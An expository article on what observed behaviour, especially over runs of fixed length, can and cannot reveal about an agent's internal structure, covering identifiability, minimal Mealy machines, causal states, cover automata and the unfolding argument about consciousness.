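# Inferring an agent's internal structure from behaviour when its runs are finite

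## The question: behaviour, structure and the length of a run

An agent, in the broad sense used in computer science and economics, is anything that receives observations and responds with actions. Its behaviour is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to every situation it can encounter. Its structure consists of the internal states it passes through in producing that behaviour, the way it updates them, and any larger parts, such as a model of its surroundings or a procedure for planning. Observers usually see a stretch of the behaviour and want to infer the structure. Econometricians face this problem when they infer supply and demand from prices, psychologists when they infer mental mechanisms from responses, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers when they test a system whose workings they cannot read.

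Two agents with different internal structures can behave identically throughout a finite run. In a simple example, both agents receive a clock tick at every step and answer 0 or 1. The first has a single internal state, and so no memory, and always answers 0. The second uses eleven internal states to count the ticks, answering 0 to the first ten and 1 to every tick after that. An observer who watches either agent for ten steps sees ten zeros. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, a post from a fellowship run by the research group Dovetail, uses similar counters, with every possible waiting time, in a proof about what collections of finite machines can do.

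A third agent counts exactly as the second does but answers 0 whatever the count. A longer run would distinguish the second agent from the agent with no memory, but no run could distinguish the third, because it always behaves like the agent with no memory. So an observer who has seen only ten zeros can't tell what the agent will do next or how it produced those zeros. The question is which facts about an agent's memory, world model, goals and decision procedure an observer can infer from its behaviour, and how the answer changes when every run stops after a fixed number of steps.

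### Histories, policies and finite-state agents

At each step an agent receives one observation and takes one action, each from a finite set. The history is the sequence of observations and actions up to the current step, and a policy is a function from histories to actions. If an agent also receives a goal, its policy takes the goal as a second input, as in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, another post from the Dovetail fellowship.

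A mathematical function is a set of input-output pairs and doesn't specify how to compute the output. *Behavior versus structure*, a short Dovetail essay, illustrates this with x + x and 2x, which are the same function computed in two ways. In a less trivial case, quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list by different methods, and each has its own running time and code length. The sorting function itself has no running time, only a shortest running time among all the algorithms that compute it.

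The simplest agents with a definite structure are finite-state agents, which automata theorists call Mealy machines. Such an agent has finitely many internal states, one of which is its starting state. A fixed rule u(q, o) gives the next state when the agent is in state q and receives observation o, and a second fixed rule gives the action for the same pair. For example, the parity agent reports whether it has received an odd number of 1s. It has two states, Even and Odd, and starts in Even. An observation of 0 leaves the state unchanged and an observation of 1 flips it. The agent answers 1 if the new state is Odd and 0 if it is Even, so on the observations 1, 0, 1, 1 it answers 1, 1, 0, 1. Even after a million observations it retains a single bit, and after any two histories that leave it in the same state, it gives the same answers to the same later observations.

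*Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* proves that some finite-state agent produces a given deterministic behaviour exactly when three conditions hold: the behaviour yields one action per observation, later observations never alter earlier actions, and all possible pasts fall into finitely many classes, where pasts in the same class lead to the same future behaviour. The third condition comes close to defining finite memory. An agent that answers 1 whenever the number of 1s it has seen is a perfect square fails this condition, because it must keep an unbounded count. Over a run of ten steps, it only has to count to ten, so a finite-state agent can match it exactly.

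The assumption of finitely many states can fail for AI systems, depending on their memory. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) models an AI agent as a finite control program with a random component, such as a language model, and some explicit memory, which may be a bounded buffer, a call stack, or external storage that the program can read and write. The number of possible configurations is finite if the memory is a bounded buffer, but not if it is a stack or store without a size limit.

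### What makes a feature identifiable

The standard account of when data can reveal a hidden mechanism comes from econometrics. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, define a structure as a probability distribution over unobserved variables together with the relations that connect them to the observed ones, and a model as a set of such structures. Two structures are equivalent when they generate the same distribution of observed variables, and a model identifies a characteristic of a structure when every equivalent structure in the model shares it. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, give the same condition for any function of a model's parameters. Statisticians mostly apply the idea to parameters, and Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, ask whether it requires a statistical model at all. An account for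 agents should not require one, because "contains a planner" is not a parameter.

Applied to agents, the definition makes a feature identifiable when any two admissible agents that produce the same data share that feature. Identifiability can therefore change with the class of admissible agents, the data or the feature chosen.

If the record in the ticking clock example shows ten zeros, we can't rule out a later 1 when the class contains every finite-state agent, because both the constant agent and the counter belong to that class. But if the class contains only agents with ten states or fewer, ten zeros are enough to show that the agent will always answer 0. Under a constant signal, each state has exactly one successor. After ten zeros, the agent has therefore either revisited a state, so it is in a loop of zeros, or answered 0 in all ten of its states, so the next tick must return it to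 one of them.

Raise the limit to eleven states and the counter is admissible again. Ten steps no longer suffice, but eleven do. Or keep the limit at ten and ask instead how many states the agent has. A one-state agent and an agent that cycles through ten states, answering 0 in each, are both admissible and both produce zeros for ever, so no run of any length identifies the number. (Automata theorists get round this by asking for the minimal machine, the finite-state agent with the fewest states that produces the behaviour.)

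Identifiability can also depend on which agent the observer faces. Koopmans and Reiersol open with a straight line relating two quantities, both measured with normally distributed errors. If the quantities are also normally distributed, the data can show only two means, two variances and a covariance, and those five numbers are compatible with any slope. If they are not, the higher-order statistics of their distribution determine the slope. Similarly, an observer of the clock agents who sees nine zeros followed by a 1 can conclude that the agent has at least ten states, but one who sees ten zeros learns nothing about its memory.

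Narrowing the class is the easiest way to get an answer and also the most open to abuse. Koopmans and Reiersol insisted that investigators choose the class from prior knowledge of the phenomenon, and possibly for simplicity, but never to make a favourite characteristic identifiable. Hendry, Lu and Mizon (2001), in *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure*, add that a correctly identified model need not correspond to the underlying structure. For example, someone who assumes that an agent has at most ten states will reason validly to a false conclusion if the agent is the eleven-state counter.

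Still, some restriction seems unavoidable. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* assumes that finite automata implement all policies, on the ground that a proof about structure needs some structural assumption. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a world model guides the agent, and derive bounds on what it will do in environments where nobody has observed it. The world model is thus part of how they define the class of agents. In other work it is the feature researchers hope to infer, so anyone comparing two results has to check which role it plays in each.

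A theorem in *MMLA* (2026), a paper on an architecture for adaptive learning, shows that observed behaviour cannot identify whether an agent changes its parameters during a run, provided that only finitely many histories can occur and the class of possible agents is wide enough. Under these conditions, a fixed rule that never alters a parameter can match an agent that rewrites its own. For each history, the rule uses the adaptive agent's action probabilities averaged over all the parameter settings that agent might have reached by then, with each setting weighted by its probability given that history. The two have the same action probabilities at the first step, so the shared environment returns the same distribution of observations, and by induction they agree on the probability of every history. The class must include a fixed rule with a separate entry for every history. If the size of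 the rule were limited, behaviour might then distinguish the two.

Collecting more samples would not remove these limits. Koopmans and Reiersol supposed that the investigator already knows the exact distribution of the observed variables, which very large samples only approach, and asked what remains unknown even then. A cap on run length imposes a similar limit. Repeating a ten-step run a million times gives increasingly precise estimates of the ten-step probabilities, but it reveals nothing about step eleven without some assumption about the class.

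### Forms of access

The data an observer can collect depends on what the observer may do to the agent. A single passive run is the least informative case. If the environment sends the parity agent only 0s, the agent's answers match those of an agent with no memory. A large archive of passive runs is more informative. For example, *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts machines of 7 to 43 states from the execution logs of language-model agents, without labels or task descriptions. These machines summarise what the agents did on the logged tasks, but the language model itself may not have corresponding states.

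A reset returns the agent to its starting state so that the observer can try another run. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* describes a three-state agent that answers 1 until it has received two 1s in a row, and 0 from then on. After the two 1s, the agent stays in its final state for the rest of the run, so the observer needs a reset to test the other two states again. If the agent and its environment are both deterministic, a reset alone just replays the same run. A reset helps when the observer can also vary what the agent receives, or when the agent acts at random and the observer wants to estimate frequencies.

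Control over the environment is therefore a separate power, and its value depends on the range of environments available. Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, gives the example of mazes without loops. A policy that follows the left-hand wall always solves them, so solving them is not evidence of planning.

If the agent accepts goals, the observer can test it by changing the goal instead of the environment. The choice of tests also limits what the observer can learn this way. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives conclusions about an agent's internal representations from guarantees that the agent does well on families of prediction tasks. These conclusions vary with the family because different tasks require different structure.

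The strongest form of access is a view of the agent's internals. This is enough for the clock agents, because anyone who can read the states and the update rule can tell the idle counter from the agent with one state. With a large system, the observer must still decide which of the visible parts, if any, amount to a goal or a world model.

### Four meanings of "finite horizon"

Researchers use "finite horizon" for at least four different limits, and a result about one of them need not hold for another.

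In some settings the agent itself stops at step T. Two agents that take the same action on every history up to T then have exactly the same behaviour. With T = 10, there is no eleventh tick at which the counter could act differently from the constant agent, so the two can differ only in structure.

In a test, more often the observer stops at T and the agent continues. The counter and the constant agent then behave differently, but only after the record ends. The record is ten zeros in both settings, but when the agent continues, those zeros support a prediction about its later behaviour only if something else, such as a limit on the number of states, rules out the counter.

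A planning horizon is a property of the agent's reasoning. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* defines it as how far the agent looks into the future when it decides what to do, and calls an agent that looks a fixed, finite number of stages ahead a "finite horizon planner". A dog that comes when its owner calls acts for a reward in the near future, whereas a person may work hard now for a holiday next year. Planning horizon and run length vary independently. An agent that plans three steps ahead may run for years, and an observer may switch off a far-sighted agent after ten steps. The observer of a test normally knows the run length T, but has to infer the planning horizon because it is part of the agent's structure.

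Finally, the limit may apply to the goals. Goal depth, written n, is the number of sub-goals that an agent must achieve in order. "Reach the door, then open it" has depth two whether the door is three steps away or three thousand, so limiting depth does not limit the number of steps. Depth is the limit that matters for the theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025), which infers from an agent's competence that it has learned a model that can predict how its environment evolves.

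From here on, "finite horizon" without further qualification means a limit on run length.

### The agent structure problem

Most of the recent work on this question belongs to agent foundations, a field that tries to define agents mathematically. Much of the discussion takes place on the online forum LessWrong, whose index page *Agent-Structure Problem* lists the posts that shaped it. In August 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth restated the question in September 2022, focusing on systems that steer far-away parts of the world. He hoped for a "selection theorem", a result that infers a system's internal organisation from its success. In April 2024, after a project with six collaborators at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, Altair posted a more careful version of the question, about the conditions under which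 agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure.

Altair splits the world into an environment and a policy, each with its own internal state. His "policy" is a mechanism with a memory, unlike the bare function defined above. At every timestep the policy receives an observation, updates its state and emits an action, and the environment then updates its own state and emits the next observation. Every policy runs in every environment of some class up to a given time, and a performance measure on the environment's states selects the policies that did well. Altair hoped for a theorem that would give a minimum degree of agent structure from run time, performance and the length of a policy's description. The limit on length was meant to exclude lookup tables. He said the team had neither a theorem nor a conjecture, because most of the terms still lacked definitions. Dovetail's *Agent structure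 problem* therefore calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture".

The data here are one overall score for each policy. An agent's structure is harder to identify from these scores than from its behaviour, because two policies can act quite differently and earn the same score. A very high score across a varied class of environments might make up for this loss, because it is hard to get, so few kinds of mechanism may be able to reach it.

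Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent's structure has three parts. A world model starts with no information about which environment the agent is in and updates on observations, roughly as in Bayesian inference. A planning module identifies candidate actions and uses the world model to predict their outcomes. A representation of the agent's values then determines which outcome it prefers, and the agent takes the corresponding action. The parity agent has a memory but nothing that could reasonably be called a planner or values, so it is not an agent in this narrower sense.

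Altair says he is very open to revising the hypothesis. He also expects that many structures would perform robustly well while falling short of ideal utility maximisation, in which an agent always takes the action to which it assigns the highest expected value. The hypothesis does not guarantee that the three parts can be cleanly separated in a working system. A single computation might perform the functions of two of them, and an observer would then need a definition of "world model" that does not rely on finding a separate component.

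Dovetail thinks either answer would be useful. If the conjecture is mostly true, external performance puts a bound on how agentic a system is, which matters to anyone who thinks that agents are the more dangerous kind of AI. If it is false, some systems perform reliably across many environments without being agents, and Dovetail regards those as safer. The worry about agents rests on a claim that *Behavior versus structure* makes in two parts. It says that agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not carry over to others, whereas agent-like structure does imply agent-like behaviour in general. The counter proves the first part. The second is too strong, because a system with all three parts of an agent will still steer badly wherever its world model is wrong.

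## What unlimited runs reveal about memory

Suppose runs can last as long as the observer likes, and the observer can reset the agent and choose its observations. In the ideal case, the observer then knows the agent's complete behaviour, meaning its action after every history, however long. If the agent is deterministic, this behaviour determines which differences between histories the agent has to remember, but not how it stores them or what else goes on inside it.

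### Equivalent histories

A deterministic agent's past observations determine its past actions, so a sequence of observations specifies a history. P(u) denotes the last action the agent takes on the sequence u, and uw denotes u followed by the observations w. Two histories u and v are equivalent when P(uw) = P(vw) for every continuation w of at least one observation. Fica and Otop (2025) use the same function P in *Active Automata Learning with Advice* to state the central theorem about such histories for Mealy machines.

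The continuation has to contain at least one observation because equivalence concerns the agent's future actions, not its most recent one. For example, an agent that copies each observation needs no memory. Its last action was 0 after the history 0 and 1 after the history 1, but after either history it will respond the same way to whatever follows, so the two should count as equivalent.

For the parity agent, the history 1 is equivalent to the history 1, 0, 1, 1. Both contain an odd number of 1s, so the agent gives the same answers after either one, whatever it receives next. The history 1 is not equivalent to the history 1, 1, because if the agent next receives a 0, it answers 1 after one history and 0 after the other. Every history belongs to one of two classes, Even or Odd, and the empty history belongs to Even.

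### The Myhill-Nerode theorem

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, in its form for agents, applies to any deterministic behaviour that gives one action per observation and never revises an action. A finite-state agent can produce such a behaviour exactly when the behaviour's histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes. Those classes are the states of the minimal machine, and any other machine that produces the behaviour with as few states differs only in the names of its states.

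The theorem goes back to Nerode (1958), in *Linear automaton transformations*, and to unpublished work by John Myhill. A year later Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, presented both results for machines that output yes or no at the end of a sequence. Myhill compared sequences by adding symbols both before and after them, which can give a machine with r states as many as r^r classes. Nerode's version adds symbols only at the end, so the number of classes equals the number of states in the smallest machine.

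The proof starts from a machine with k states. If the histories u and v leave it in the same state, its update rule takes it through the same states on any continuation, so it gives the same answers. The two histories are therefore equivalent, and there can be at most k equivalence classes.

For the converse, we build a machine whose states are the classes. It starts in the class of the empty history. When it is in the class of u and receives the observation o, it takes the action P(uo) and moves to the class of uo. These rules don't depend on which member of the class we pick. If u and v are equivalent, then P(uo) = P(vo), because o is itself a continuation. The histories uo and vo are also equivalent, because following uo with w is the same as following u with ow, and likewise for v. By induction on length, the machine takes the right action after every history.

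No machine can have fewer states than there are classes, as the first half of the proof showed. A machine with exactly as many states must therefore devote one state to each class, and the behaviour then dictates every transition and every action. That leaves only the names of the states open. For the parity agent, the construction gives back the machine we started with:

| Current class | Observation | Action | Next class |
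|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | 1 | 1 | Odd |
| Odd | 0 | 1 | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | 0 | Even |

*Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* characterises finite-state agents with this version of the theorem. The ban on revision matters because, without it, a rule could give the right number of actions but make the first action depend on whether the whole sequence of observations has even or odd length, as in one of the post's examples. An agent following this rule would have to know when the run will end before its first action. By contrast, the theorem doesn't need a separate assumption that the agent applies the same update rule at every step, because the machine built from the classes does so automatically.

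### An agent that has to count

The agent that answers 1 whenever its count of 1s is a perfect square has infinitely many classes, because no two counts are equivalent.

A history of m 1s can be distinguished from a longer history of n 1s by sending more 1s. For a whole number k large enough that k² is greater than m and 2k + 1 is greater than n − m, the number to send is k² − m. The smaller count becomes k², so the agent answers 1. The larger becomes k² + (n − m), which lies strictly between k² and (k + 1)², so the agent answers 0. With counts of 3 and 5, a single further 1 produces 4 and 6. Since this works for any two counts, there are infinitely many classes and no finite-state agent can produce the behaviour.

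Some of these differences take a long time to appear. An observer comparing histories of 10,001 and 10,002 1s must send at least 199 more 1s before the answers differ, because the next square is 10,201. If run length is capped, histories that are not equivalent can become indistinguishable, and the minimal machine may no longer be unique.

The perfect-square agent still has a minimal machine, but an infinite one. *Well-Pointed Coalgebras* (2013) reports Samuel Eilenberg's theorem that every behaviour of this kind, whether or not it needs finite memory, has a unique machine in which every state is reachable and no two states respond alike. For this agent, the machine is a counter with one state for each whole number. The complete behaviour therefore shows that the agent must keep an exact count, which is more informative than knowing only that finite memory isn't enough.

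### What the minimal machine identifies

If two histories are not equivalent, any deterministic agent that produces the behaviour must be in a different internal configuration after each, because from the same configuration it would respond identically to any given continuation. This holds whatever the agent is made of, so the distinctions between histories are identifiable even when the admissible class contains every deterministic mechanism. If the histories fall into N equivalence classes, the agent needs at least log₂ N bits of memory.

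An environment can add to the agent's internal memory by recording its actions and later returning them as observations. Vardhan, who wrote the post on realizability, agreed with a commenter on this point in a discussion beneath the post. Suppose an environment shows the parity agent its own previous answer along with each new bit. An agent with no memory can then track the parity by repeating the displayed answer when the new bit is 0 and flipping it when the bit is 1. To find out where the memory is, the observer has to display false answers. An agent without memory will base its next answers on them, whereas one that keeps its own record of the parity can ignore them.

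The minimal machine may also be much smaller than the agent. A parity agent could count 1s modulo four and answer 1 when the count is 1 or 3. It would have four states but need only two, since counts of 0 and 2 lead to the same answers on any later inputs, as do counts of 1 and 3. It could also have any number of states that it never reaches from its starting state. *Foundations of Digital Circuits* (2025) describes the same relation for Mealy machines, where many machines correspond to one function from input streams to output streams, and the machine constructed from that function has the fewest states.

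An agent can even have infinite memory when its behaviour needs only finite memory. In another example from *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, the agent reads a binary number digit by digit and reports the remainder after dividing it by k. Its later answers depend on the past only through the current remainder, so there are at most k classes. But an agent might store the whole number, which grows with every digit, and divide it afresh each time. A finite number of classes therefore shows that finite memory is enough for the behaviour, but not that the agent's own memory is finite.

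The observer also cannot tell whether the agent keeps a running summary or consults a transcript. Rabin and Scott compared machines that read a sequence once, from left to right, with machines that have a fixed number of states but can move back and forth over the sequence. They found that going back gives no extra power, because a one-way machine can keep in a finite memory any relevant information that the other machine can get by rereading.

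Unlimited runs also don't determine the physical form of the states. Rabin and Scott defined internal states so that the number of wires, tubes or relays in a machine would not matter. In a recurrent neural network, which updates a list of numbers at each observation, many different lists may correspond to one class, and no single unit has to represent it. The same minimal machine could also describe a short program with one variable.

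The number of states depends partly on a convention. A Mealy machine chooses its action from its state and the current observation, so the copying agent needs one state. A Moore machine first updates its state and then chooses its action from the new state alone, so the copying agent needs two. Converting a Mealy machine into a Moore machine can multiply the number of states by as much as the number of possible actions. To interpret a claim that an agent "has ten states", we therefore need to know which convention it uses and whether the number refers to the agent itself or to its minimal machine.

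The minimal machine doesn't show whether an agent plans, either. Suppose one agent simulates the outcome of each available move before it acts, while another has the resulting choices built into its rules. If they always act alike, they have the same minimal machine, because the machine specifies only an action and a next state for each state and observation, not the computation that produces them. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether an agent has a world model or a representation of values. A planner might need a long memory, but needing one doesn't show that an agent plans, since the perfect-square agent needs unlimited memory just to count.

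### Causal states of random agents

An agent that acts at random may respond differently when an observer replays the same observations, so comparing single actions no longer works. Computational mechanics, a theory of how processes store and transform information, compares probabilities instead. Two pasts belong to the same causal state when they lead to the same probabilities for future events.

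Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, apply this definition to agents. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state when

Pr(future actions | future observations, h) = Pr(future actions | future observations, h′)

for every possible sequence of future observations. The agent does not foresee those observations. The observer fixes a sequence of them and asks how likely each sequence of actions would be. A history must now include past actions, because a random agent's actions can carry information that its observations do not.

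An agent that reports the correct parity with 90% probability still has two causal states, although the observer needs many runs to estimate the difference between them. An agent that chooses each action by a fresh coin toss has one causal state, however irregular its actions look.

The machine built from an agent's causal states is an ε-transducer, the subject of *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014). It is the unique minimal machine among those that predict the behaviour fully and are "unifilar", meaning that the current state, observation and action together determine the next state. For processes without inputs, *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) explains that minimality means the causal states store less information than the states of any rival model that predicts equally well.

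The restriction to unifilar machines matters because a random agent's own states need not be unifilar. Baltieri and colleagues describe an environment with a single hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, another leaves it unchanged, and each observation is a noisy reading of it. Exchanging the roles of agent and environment gives an agent with two internal states. Suppose its answers are wrong 10% of the time. Just after a reset, it answers 1 with probability 50%. If it does, and the observer then holds the bit fixed, the probability of another 1 is 82%, rising to about 89% after two 1s in a row and 89.9% after three. Each extra 1 makes the observer surer of the hidden bit and raises the probability of another 1 slightly, so the agent has infinitely many causal states.

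The deterministic theorem therefore holds in only one direction for random agents. If an agent has finitely many causal states, a finite machine can reproduce its behaviour, but a finite random agent can have infinitely many causal states. In this example, the agent stores one bit, while the causal states describe what an observer must track to predict it. Causal states give a lower bound on the agent's memory only if the agent's states are unifilar, meaning that each action can involve fresh randomness but the state update has no hidden randomness.

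The number of causal states also depends on where histories begin. Consider an agent that tosses a coin when it starts and repeats the result forever. If histories begin at the reset, there are three causal states: one before the first answer, one after a 0 and one after a 1. If every history extends infinitely far into the past, as Baltieri and colleagues assume, the state before the first answer disappears. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) makes the general point that finite or infinite pasts and futures define different kinds of causal state.

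All of these definitions let the observer consider any continuation, including ones the agent's usual environment would never supply. Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted version, which keeps only the continuations that can occur and sends all others to a separate failure state. They prove that the joint probabilities of actions and observations fully determine the restricted model, so an observer who watches long enough to learn those probabilities can work out the model without intervening.

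The restricted model can be far simpler than the full one. When Baltieri and colleagues connect their hidden-bit environment to a controller that never holds the bit for more than two steps in a row, the environment's infinitely many causal states shrink to five, plus the failure state. The parity agent has one ordinary state in an environment that sends only 0s. But the restriction can also add states that have nothing to do with the agent's memory. If the environment strictly alternates between 0 and 1, the memoryless copying agent has two ordinary states, because a different observation is possible after each. These states reflect the environment's memory, which a passive observer could easily mistake for the agent's own.

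## What a fixed run length makes indistinguishable

If every run stops after T steps, an observer can't show that any agent needs infinite memory, even after trying every possible sequence of observations. With runs of unlimited length, an observer can show this about some agents, such as the one that checks for perfect squares.

### A finite tree for every behaviour

To match a deterministic agent for T steps, we can build a machine whose states are the nodes of a tree, with one node for every sequence of fewer than T observations. The machine starts at the node for the empty history. When it is at the node for u and receives the observation o, it takes the action P(uo) and moves to the node for uo. The tree has no nodes for sequences of T observations, but the run ends at step T, so the machine's next state makes no difference. With k possible observations, the tree has 1 + k + k² + … +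 k^(T−1) nodes, or 1,023 for two observations and ten steps. For an agent that acts at random, the tree must also branch on past actions, and each node stores action probabilities instead of single actions, but the tree is still finite.

If each node counts as a state, the tree is a finite-state agent, so finite memory is enough to produce any behaviour for T steps. Learning that finite memory is enough for a particular agent's first T steps therefore rules out nothing, not even behaviour that no computer program could produce in full. Suppose an agent receives a clock tick at each step, and its action at step t reports whether the t-th program on a fixed list would ever halt. No algorithm gives the right answer at every step, but the first ten answers are only ten bits, and a chain of ten nodes can produce them.

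### A rival for every agent

Knowing an agent's whole behaviour up to step T doesn't settle what it does at step T + 1. For any finite-state agent with n states and at least two possible actions, we can build a rival that tracks the same state q and also counts its steps up to T. The rival takes the same actions as the original for the first T steps and a different action at every step after that. It needs at most n(T + 1) states. With T = 10, the parity agent's rival has at most 22 states, and it reports the correct parity for ten steps and the wrong parity from then on.

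Some rivals are harder to detect. One might differ from the parity agent at step eleven only if all eleven observations were 1s, and give the same answer on the other 2,047 of the 2,048 possible sequences. An observer who extended the runs to eleven steps would still have to try that one sequence to tell the two apart.

Longer runs can eliminate any particular rival, because its behaviour differs from the agent's at a definite step, but another rival remains for each new T. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* proves a related result about the clock agents. For every n, some finite-state agent answers 0 until step n and 1 at step n, but no single agent can end every run with its first 1. The post attributes this to the memory required. The ban on revising actions is enough to rule out such an agent, because at the third tick it would have to answer 1 if the run was about to stop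 and 0 if it was going to continue.

Choosing the smallest machine that fits the data rules out the rivals above, because they have more states than the agents they imitate. It may still leave more than one candidate, because the smallest machine is guaranteed to be unique only when runs are unlimited.

### Similar histories

Two histories are equivalent if they match on every continuation, but in a bounded run the observer can try only the continuations that still fit. Histories u and v are similar if P(uw) = P(vw) for every non-empty continuation w for which neither uw nor vw is longer than T. Champarnaud, Guingne and Hansel (2005) study the corresponding relation for machines that output yes or no at the end of a sequence, in *Similarity Relations and Cover Automata*.

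Suppose an agent receives a clock tick at every step and answers 0, 0, 1, and then the run stops. The possible histories contain zero, one, two or three ticks. The next action is 0 after zero ticks or one tick, and 1 after two ticks. The first two histories differ in the action after next, which is 0 after zero ticks and 1 after one tick. So no two of these three histories are similar. After three ticks the run has ended, which leaves no further actions to compare, so this history is similar to all the others.

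Similarity is therefore not transitive. The history of no ticks is similar to that of three ticks, which is similar to that of one tick, but the histories of no ticks and one tick are not similar. Equivalence sorted histories into separate classes, which gave us the states of the minimal machine. Under similarity, the history of three ticks could go into the same class as any of the others.

The smallest machine needs three states, which we can call A, B and C. In A it answers 0 and moves to B, in B it answers 0 and moves to C, and in C it answers 1. Its next state after C is free, which gives three minimal agents:

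| State after C | Actions | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 001001… | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0010101… | 0 | 1 |
| C | 001111… | 1 | 1 |

A fourth step separates the agent that stays in C from the two that leave it, and a fifth step separates those two. Five steps are enough to distinguish any two agents that behave differently and have at most three states each, by a general bound covered in the next section. But if the agent itself stops after step 3, the three machines behave identically, because they differ only in the free transition and no run ever uses it.

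The parity agent is the only two-state agent that fits the data unless runs are very short. If runs last two steps, the observer sees how the agent responds after a first 1, but not which state it enters after the second observation. Each of the two transitions out of Odd could therefore lead to either state, so four two-state agents fit the data. With three steps, the third observation tests both transitions, and only the parity agent fits.

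Champarnaud and colleagues show that transitivity can fail only when the longest of the three histories is the link between the other two. If u is similar to v, and v is similar to z, the longest of the three, then every continuation that fits after z also fits after u and v, so u is similar to z. But if z is the link, u and v may have room for continuations that are too long for z, and the agent may respond to those differently after u than after v.

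This partial transitivity is enough to fix the size of the smallest machine, which has as many states as there are histories in the largest set in which no two are similar. The proof by Champarnaud and colleagues covers any relation that has this partial transitivity and still holds when the same observations are added to both histories, so it applies to actions as well as to yes-or-no answers. An observer who knows the complete behaviour up to T can therefore put a lower bound on the agent's memory. For example, any agent that answers 0, 0, 1 has at least three states, whatever it does afterwards.

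### The cost of finding a smallest machine

Computer scientists first studied this problem as a way to compress finite languages, which are finite sets of sequences. *Minimal Cover-Automata for Finite Languages* (Santean, Campeanu and Yu, 2001) defines a cover automaton as a machine that accepts every sequence in the set and may also accept sequences longer than any in the set. To check whether a sequence belongs to the set, a user runs the machine and also checks the sequence's length. For the set of all sequences of up to ten ticks, an exact machine needs twelve states, eleven to count the ticks and one to reject anything longer. A cover automaton needs only one state, because it can accept every sequence.

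The smallest cover automaton may not be unique. Câmpeanu and Pãun (2003), in *Counting the number of minimal DFCA obtained by merging states*, note that merging similar states in a different order can give a different machine, and count the machines that can result. Every order still leads to a machine of the smallest size, because a grouping of similar histories is minimal once no two of its groups can merge, as Champarnaud and colleagues prove.

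Finding one of these machines takes fairly little computation. For a starting machine with n states, the original algorithm takes time that grows as n⁴. Champarnaud and colleagues report that later algorithms reduced this to n² and then to n log n. But n can be very large if the only starting machine available is the tree of all histories.

Engineers call the more general problem minimising an incompletely specified machine, meaning a Mealy machine in which some actions or next states are unspecified. The 0, 0, 1 agent has one unspecified entry, its next state after C. If the gaps can occur anywhere, finding the smallest machine that fits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The capped problem is easier because the observer knows every action up to T and all the gaps come afterwards. An observer who has tried only some of the possible sequences also has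 gaps in earlier steps, and may face the hard version.

### Unrolling a recurrent network

A cap on run length can also hide whether an agent has a feedback loop. A recurrent neural network feeds its internal numbers back into itself at each step, while a feed-forward network passes signals through its layers in one direction only. *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019), a primer for biologists, describes how to turn a recurrent network into a feed-forward one by copying the recurrent units for every time step and connecting each copy to the next instead of back to itself. All the copies keep the same connection strengths. The two networks are equivalent if the feed-forward one is as deep as the number of steps the recurrent one is meant to run.

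An unrolled parity agent would have one layer per step, each combining the parity so far with the new observation. For a ten-step run, it would need ten copies of the update rule, far fewer than the tree's 1,023 nodes. It would have no layer for an eleventh observation, whereas the recurrent version can continue indefinitely.

*Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) observes that every recurrent network that runs for a finite time has a feed-forward equivalent, but that some of these equivalents would need more units and connections than a brain or a device could realistically have. The difference between the two designs can also be small. Residual networks, a common feed-forward design in machine vision, become formally equivalent to recurrent networks if certain layers are forced to share their connection strengths.

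According to *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, unrolling a network the size of the human brain for even a few hundred milliseconds might take "supra-astronomical" resources. That seems too pessimistic for the method described above, which multiplies the number of units only by the number of time steps. The estimate is more plausible for converting the network into a table or a very shallow network, whose size can grow exponentially.

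### The unfolding argument

Unrolling is central to a dispute in consciousness science about whether structure matters when behaviour can't reveal it. Integrated Information Theory (IIT) assigns every system a number, Φ, which depends on how its parts causally affect one another, and counts a system as conscious when Φ is above zero. Recurrent Processing Theory (RPT) holds that the first sweep of visual signals through the brain is unconscious and that consciousness begins when higher areas send signals back to lower ones. Under both theories, a purely feed-forward system is never conscious.

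Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, call these "causal structure theories" and argue against them from four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in research on consciousness rest on subjective reports.
2. For every recurrent system there is a feed-forward system with the same input-output function, and the reverse also holds.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function unless it measures their internal workings.
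4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they want to discover.

They conclude that causal structure theories are either false or outside science. The theories are false if their supporters accept that the feed-forward copy can be conscious, and outside science if their supporters deny it, because no experiment can support the denial.

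Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the recurrent part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feed-forward implant. The implant receives the same nerve signals and sends out the same signals, so the rest of the brain behaves as before. The patient still reports hearing the rain and enjoying music. A supporter of IIT or RPT must either accept that the patient still hears consciously or say that the patient's hearing has changed in a way that no report could reveal.

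#### Does the copy exist?

Even some defenders of IIT accept that feed-forward copies exist. *Consciousness* (2014) grants that a feed-forward network can approximate any network with feedback "for computations bounded by a maximal time-step", calls feed-forward networks zombies, and infers that there can be no ultimate Turing test for consciousness. The copy needs this time limit because a network with a fixed number of layers can't process an unlimited sequence of observations. But every experiment ends, and the copy can have enough layers for the whole experiment, so the limit does little to protect IIT.

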